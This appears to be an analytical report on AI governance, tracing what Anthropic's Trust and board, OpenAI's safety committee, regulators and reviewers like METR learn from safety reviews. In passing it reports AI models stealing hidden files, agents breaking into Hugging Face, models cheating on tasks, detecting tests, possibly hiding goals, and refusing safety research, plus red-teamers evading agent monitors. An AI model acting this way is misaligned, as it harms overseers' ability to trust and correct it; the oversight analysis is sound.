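The Trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of the seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to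 Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Neither special share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's profits.

The Trust's right to appoint a majority of the board may not give it a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board split three to three, the chief executive could break the tie. By leaving one seat empty, the Trust had given up its majority, at least for the time being.

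Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Running a drug company has therefore given him useful experience of data monitoring committees, though from the sponsor's side. Under the governance section of the scaling policy, Risk Reports and updates about breaches go to the board as a whole, and the section does not mention the committee.

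Because the Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and its committee for nominations and corporate governance does not have to be independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Ways to overrule the Trust

People have argued since well before the listing about whether stockholders could overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The post also argued that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

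In October 2026 loops looked for a way to dissolve the Trust in the certificate of incorporation then in force and did not find one. Under the certificate, shareholders could convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the Trust agreed. Loops inferred that any way to dissolve it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing introduced another way to overrule the Trust. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if they act together with the employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. He adds that they receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most votes.

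If he is right, the chief executive and the other founders would need staff support to defeat the trustees. That is a better safeguard than a vote of outside investors, since some employees will have read the unredacted Risk Report. It is still a weak safeguard in a dispute about slowing down, because many employees own ordinary stock whose value could fall if Anthropic delayed a model.

The founders' share will eventually expire, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard. The prospectus says that if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow its provisions on public benefit.

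### What investors are told

Ordinary shareholders receive general warnings, but they learn no more about a particular safety review than the rest of the public does. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* reports that Anthropic tells them it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public-benefit purpose, even if this reduces the near-term value of their shares. Anthropic also warns that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of ordinary shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes a warning that public investors cannot change the result of votes and director elections "regardless of how they vote".

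The prospectus also lists dangers from the models themselves, including blackmail by a model that nobody controls. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as normal as possible to investors.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a stronger promise. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the scaling policy, under which Anthropic might go ahead with a risky model because its rivals had done so. An investor who wanted to know which statement Anthropic followed for a particular release would need to see the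 executives' reasoning. The public version of the Risk Report should contain at least some of it.

### Whether the Trust is a real check

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone who represents the public. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so managers cannot easily replace a trustee who asks awkward questions.

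The trustees could also act on a bad answer. A majority of the board can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive, and although the Trust can't do so directly, it can remove directors who refuse to act. This gives the chief executive a reason to take the trustees' questions seriously, even if they never use the power. Since April, the trustees have also been able to ask for an independent opinion on a Risk Report before deciding how concerned to be.

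The case against the Trust is partly about expertise. It is meant to have five trustees, whom the prospectus describes as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. A trustee can be excellent at corporate governance and still accept a claim about test results that a specialist would question.

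The larger weakness is that the Trust's strongest power is so drastic. If the trustees read a Risk Report and think the executives should have waited two months to release a model, it may already be on sale. They can ask questions and request a review, but to force a change they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace the directors. Trustees would understandably hesitate to do that over one disputed judgment, especially at a newly listed company that has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. They would be more likely to use a much weaker power, such as one to delay a release for 30 days.

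The Trust therefore seems better placed to influence Anthropic over several years than to stop a particular release. It can appoint directors who read Risk Reports closely and decline to reappoint those who don't. That influence depends on the trustees noticing a pattern of poor judgment before it leads to serious harm.

Most of the Trust's publicly known actions are appointments, such as Narasimhan's. No case has come to light in which it removed a director, requested an external review or rejected a proposed reviewer, or in which either the Trust or the board refused to approve a Risk Report. This is only weak evidence that the two bodies have been passive, because the power to request reviews dates from April 2026 and the Trust may ask for one in private.

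## What do the boards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers learn?

OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that it has twice formally requested a delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly halt a release. But Anthropic's executives must send every Risk Report to their board and the Trust, while OpenAI has published no rule requiring its executives to send the committee every finding. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have published even less about what their directors are told.

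### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company. Each has its own board, but nearly the same people sit on both. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board.

In the invented case, a model stole 11 of 40 hidden files, and an executive let one research team keep the internet access that reviewers had wanted to cut off. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group would see that score and anything that affects how to interpret it, such as the two-hour limit. It would then send the chief executive its recommendation and reasons.

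The framework is much less specific after that. The committee "will be given visibility into processes", and it "can review decisions" and require reports and information from leadership. The first phrase guarantees information only about processes, so directors could know exactly how OpenAI tests for hacking ability without hearing that the latest model had stolen 11 files. The second gives them a right to ask, but no document goes to them automatically, and executives have no deadline for providing one. Directors could discover the research team's exception by comparing the group's recommendation with the chief executive's decision, but they would have little reason to do that for a model that nobody was about to release. If they objected, the board could reverse the decision or order a different course.

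The committee seems to learn about public releases earlier. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's chair has also referred to a "final review", which suggests that the committee sees at least some models before launch. OpenAI has promised less for internal use. In November 2026, it wrote only that the committee may oversee its judgments at each stage and that those judgments "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

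OpenAI's framework also lacks two channels that Anthropic's board has. OpenAI promises to investigate reports that someone has broken the framework, but not to tell the committee about them. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, but the framework does not require a board vote.

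### Rules under revision

The 2025 framework is an imperfect guide to current practice while OpenAI rewrites it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new safety documentation for training. Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that follows OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in a review that the published text did not mention that OpenAI now had two boards.

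The more serious problem concerned Astra. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the "critical" level, and said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as critical for cybersecurity. It described stronger safeguards, but OpenAI had not yet updated the framework to set a standard for them, as Not For Private Gain noted. A board committee ought to catch a departure like this. Perhaps it did, and was satisfied with the safeguards, but OpenAI has not published the committee's view.

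The committee has a firmer promise about a different document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Material updates "will be presented" to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. That promise does not extend to what reviewers conclude when they apply the framework. Under the framework, staff respond to a safety incident by notifying "appropriate internal teams" and working out whether the law requires a report to the authorities, but the procedure does not mention the committee.

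### What former directors said about 2022 and 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with directors. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

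In another case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without first getting approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, OpenAI's independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had.

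Hagey also reports that Altman told directors the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the crisis, replied for OpenAI. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and that an outside law firm had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That conclusion addresses why the directors acted but does not settle whether they had received accurate information about safety.

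The India case shows how a right to ask can fail, since no director would have thought to ask about a test they had never heard of. But the request for documents worked because Toner already had a specific claim to check. A month after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group to help the leadership and the board prepare for risks.

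### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint its directors, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have objected, but both agreed not to in exchange for a list of commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

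The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by both sides and dated 27 October, contains California's conditions. OpenAI's safety and security committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power is valuable because executives cannot defend a launch simply by showing that they followed those thresholds. On safety and security, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

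The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This should bring information to the committee before a decision, because the committee can't sensibly approve something it hasn't seen. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security action. A major release presumably counts, but one research team's internet access might not.

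The clearest duty is to inform the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He "will receive" everything regularly shared with the company's directors, and anything else shared with them about safety. But he is entitled only to what the company's board gets, so this right would not help him if executives kept a problem from that board, as they reportedly did with the India test.

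### What the attorneys general hear

OpenAI must tell California's attorney general very little about its models, and most of what it must disclose concerns its corporate structure. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, any change that weakens its own right to appoint directors, or moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine it at the nonprofit's expense.

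The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters out of state, but it does not require the company to tell the state if reviewers conclude that a new model could attack a bank without human help.

Safety reviews could still come up in meetings with the attorney general's office. Senior people from the company "will also be available" to meet the office every quarter, and members of another of the nonprofit's board committees will be available twice a year. OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. An official who already suspected a problem could ask about it at these meetings. The company must also publish a progress report at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require the report to cover safety reviews.

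Delaware's terms are very similar to California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers for the committee, the same information rights for its chair, and advance notice to the state's attorney general of significant changes in corporate governance. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, only California's terms require notice of a move out of the state.

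The two documents also differ slightly on who must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware wanted two such directors within a year, including Kolter. California wanted Kolter and "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". In September 2026, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. This appears to satisfy Delaware. Read literally, California's wording requires somebody who was already a director in October 2025, though I doubt either side cares much about the difference.

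Unlike OpenAI's frameworks, the memorandum is an agreement that the company cannot change alone. It ends only if both parties consent in writing, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes. (California has since sued OpenAI over its 2026 incidents, as ITPro reported.)

### How the committee has used its position

The best evidence about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. Many other times it asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

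This is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. The informal requests may matter more than the formal ones, because executives who expect another round of questions have a reason to bring better answers the first time. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why, so it is hard to say whether the delays made anything safer.

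Not For Private Gain is more sceptical. It considers the restructuring a major loss for the public and looked hard for problems. It found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. It also could not establish whether executives had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

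The lack of staff could be a serious handicap. The committee has no known counterpart to the statistician who serves a clinical trial's monitoring committee. It can borrow company employees, because the memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable help from them and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements about how much. But those employees work for the managers whose decisions the committee is checking. Christiano's appointment helps, because he did technical research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is also unlikely to be easily reassured, since a day after joining he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

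Employees can also write to the committee themselves. Three safety researchers did so in October 2026, just after OpenAI dismissed them, in an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). One had co-led the company's work on safety cases, and another had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They wrote that what the company had said about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

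Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the dismissals. But if the researchers are right about the fear, the committee has lost a useful source of information, since in 2022 the directors learned about India from an employee in a corridor rather than through a formal process.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The frameworks these four companies published in 2025 mostly kept findings inside the company. They predate California's reporting law, which took effect in January 2026, so they do not cover everything the companies must do now.

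Google DeepMind assigned the review of a worrying model to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share" information with appropriate government authorities. This commitment is weakly worded and applies only in narrow circumstances. If the company believed its safeguards worked, it would see no unmitigated risk to report, and a government that might have disagreed would not be told under this commitment.

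Microsoft left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta left it to a leadership team. Neither described how a finding would reach the board. xAI said it might notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, which is more like an emergency call than a report on a safety review. The frameworks gave directors at all four companies no particular right to hear about important findings, though they may well do so in the ordinary course of business.

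| Recipient | Trigger | Content | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Major releases; otherwise its own requests | "Will be given visibility into processes"; can require reports | No deadline; apparently before major releases | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Chair of that committee | Anything shared with the company's board on safety, or regularly on other matters | "Will receive" the same information | No separate deadline | Attends the company's board without a vote |
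| California's attorney general | Changes to OpenAI's structure or the committee's authority; regular meetings | Nonprofit "will provide" notice; nothing specific on findings | 21 days ahead for four kinds of change; quarterly and twice-yearly meetings | Can question OpenAI, hire experts and go to court |
| Delaware's attorney general | Significant changes in corporate governance | "Will be provided with advance notice" | In advance | Supervises the nonprofit under state law |
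| Governments (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Critical capability level with unmitigated, material risk | DeepMind would "aim to share" information | Not stated | None under the framework |
| Law enforcement (xAI, 2025) | Imminent threat of serious harm | Possible notification | When xAI learns of the threat | Ordinary legal powers |
| Boards of Microsoft and Meta (2025) | None stated | None stated | None stated | Ordinary powers of a board |

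The strength of a promise depends on both its wording and the document it appears in. "Will receive" and "will be given visibility" are equally firm, but the first is in an agreement that a court can enforce, while the second is in a company policy that OpenAI's leadership can change after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. "Aim to share" is weaker because it states only an intention, and "may be reviewed" doesn't state even an intention.

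When OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework, it could fix the largest gap by requiring executives to send the committee each of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and their decision on it. Directors would then no longer have to guess when to ask.

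## What do government testing institutes and private evaluators see?

Government testing institutes run their own tests on developers' models, usually by agreement and often before release. They can do this without learning what the developer's reviewers concluded. Private evaluators have had more access to the reviews. METR has read non-public versions of Anthropic's risk assessments, questioned the company's staff and published its disagreements, although until recently Anthropic had the right to block publication.

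### Testing a model and reading the review of it

In the invented case, a model stole 11 of 40 hidden files when testers allowed it two hours per exercise. Suppose the developer gives a government institute access to the model, and it steals 19 when the institute's testers allow ten hours. The institute now knows something the developer does not, but it has not heard that one of the developer's specialists dissented, or that an executive let a research team keep its internet access. Someone who read the developer's assessment might learn both facts and notice the two-hour limit but, without new tests, would not know how much the limit mattered.

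The best-known agreements are about testing. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. It also announced plans for joint research and feedback to the companies, but did not mention their internal safety reviews. The UK AI Security Institute published reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Such reports give the public measurements from someone other than the developer. But neither institute has the legal power to stop a release because of its findings.

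OpenAI had already announced its main conclusion about Astra in August, so the institutes did not need a private channel to learn it. An agency that knew only the conclusion could focus its tests on hacking but could not check the reasons for OpenAI's doubt.

Anthropic's scaling policy does not require it to share its findings with the institutes either. Under the policy, unredacted or lightly redacted Risk Reports go to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, employees and external reviewers. The policy lists no government agency among the recipients, though the law may separately require disclosure to one. Its closest equivalent to a government channel covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop one, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers advice on detecting and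 responding to those routes.

The institutes also share information with the developer, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic had written that its earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially often in the UK institute's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused less. METR objected that this improvement was weak evidence until somebody knew its cause. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause in private, and METR dropped the objection. The public report did not include the explanation, so readers could learn the government's test result but not what had changed since.

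### Anthropic's terms for external reviewers

Anthropic has published the most detailed terms for sharing findings with outsiders. It asks external reviewers to comment publicly on a private version of the Risk Report within 30 days. It can give reviewers different sections, as long as every section goes to at least one reviewer.

These reviewers may see more than most of Anthropic's own staff, who receive a minimally redacted report. Anthropic may withhold text from reviewers for legal reasons, but not merely because the text is sensitive or might leak.

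The reviewers must know how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The conflict-of-interest rules also apply to everyone above the reviewers in their own organisation, and sharing a home with an Anthropic employee counts as a close personal relationship. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like itself.

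A review should cover whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. It should also judge the redactions in the public version without revealing what they hide. If Anthropic deleted the paragraph about the two-hour limit and called it a trade secret, the reviewer could not mention the limit, but could say publicly that a redaction concealed a serious weakness in the tests. Under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

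### When a review is compulsory

A full external review is required only when the Trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

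The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted. The policy does not list who can declare a model highly capable, which depends on what Anthropic concludes. Other kinds of dangerous findings do not count as high capability, so if Anthropic concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and then deleted most of its reasoning from the public report, nobody would have to review the report unless the Trust asked.

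Williams and Freund criticised these narrow conditions soon after Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, before the Trust had the power to request a review. They wrote that Anthropic would in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Anthropic answered that it was treating the practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures existed for this kind of review. Williams and Freund replied that even if that was true, Anthropic could help such organisations get started by committing to work with them.

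Anthropic has invited more reviews than its policy requires. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report even though, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review when the report came out. Thezvi thought the trustees should request one next time.

### A sabotage report, revised after review

The first of these reviews was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a critique by two Anthropic employees. METR, which had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts, agreed with the conclusion. The employees' critique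 showed the public the kind of feedback that normally goes only to executives, directors and trustees.

METR's review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. It began on 11 February 2026, when Anthropic shared a draft that included five passages missing from the public version. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

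METR's first objection was that Anthropic's tests might not have revealed a model with bad intentions. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell artificial scenarios from real work, which would make good behaviour in those scenarios less reassuring. It had also seen the model cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from its testers. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

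Anthropic revised the report within three weeks. METR then withdrew two objections it considered significant and six minor ones. In one of these, it had asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably in a form that tests could disprove. METR kept its two main objections and recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

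Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably exaggerated how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A reader who saw only the published score would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

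### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey in its next assessment, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it.

Five of the 16 had initially answered differently, with three saying it was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five to clarify what they meant. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, corrected this. Anthropic had since told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR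 found the miscount only by going back to the survey with more information.

METR found larger problems with the survey itself. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance of the model replacing a researcher would have counted as not believing it. METR wanted an option below 1%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the threshold. Anthropic questioned people again only if their first answer implied a higher risk. METR had no particular reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

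METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this view largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating whole fields of research. METR (2026) wrote in a summary that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report.

This complicates any plan to rely on reviewers before a release. METR had made a similar admission in March, when it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on whether to release the model would have had only the written evidence, and might well have asked Anthropic for more tests.

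METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It advised readers to prefer the original, which judged the report as METR received it.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its 186-page second Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

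METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report, because it lacked the expertise. An external review provides little evidence about sections the reviewer did not read, but outsiders who hear that METR reviewed the report may think it approved the whole document.

The reviews were also slow. METR published its first review of a section of the August Risk Report 67 days after the report came out and its second after 83 days, while Anthropic may publish a new Risk Report every three months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

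The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than the one over the survey, because it concerns whether Anthropic's own warning should have been triggered.

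METR based its view on a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress, and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports these figures, along with a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

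If Cotra is right, one of the two conditions for compulsory review has been met. METR's central estimate is close to the doubling that the policy describes, but its range extends well to either side. Cotra's opinion does not trigger a review, because Anthropic itself has to conclude that the condition has been met. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

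### Who controls what METR publishes

METR's contracts did not immediately include the policy's promise that reviewers may publish freely. In October 2026, more than three months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic still had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. This did not necessarily break the policy, because the policy may not have required this review. Anthropic never used the veto in any of the reviews that METR published, and it let METR say publicly that the Opus 4.6 and February reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if either had been suppressed.

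| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, private answers | Veto or redact | Detail from one minor point |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the Risk Report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
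| Research acceleration study, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

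Anthropic showed METR more in November than in March, but METR could pass on less of the important evidence. In March, the hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and METR thought publishing them would not much improve the public's understanding. In November, the hidden evidence was central, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of it. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence.

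Other developers accepted somewhat similar terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside four companies. METR read the reasoning that the companies' internal models wrote out as they worked, and surveyed 349 technical staff. It gave each company a private report first. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR reported that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

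### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, as part of Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work alongside employees instead of waiting for a finished report. In the invented case, someone reading the assessment could notice a questionable time limit, but an embedded evaluator might also hear that one research team had kept its internet access.

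Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. SecureBio could be particularly useful, since METR's reviews have not covered biological weapons.

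OpenAI followed in November with its agreements with METR and three other evaluators. It had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Exercises like these test a safeguard directly, so they can find faults that the developer's reviewers didn't know about.

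The team embedded at Anthropic has had little time to show results. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no assessment from that team. McCandlish said that the investigation of research acceleration was separate from the embedding and had begun well before it.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six evaluators could not audit a frontier AI lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He still preferred this to nothing, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security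 welcomed the arrangement as "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

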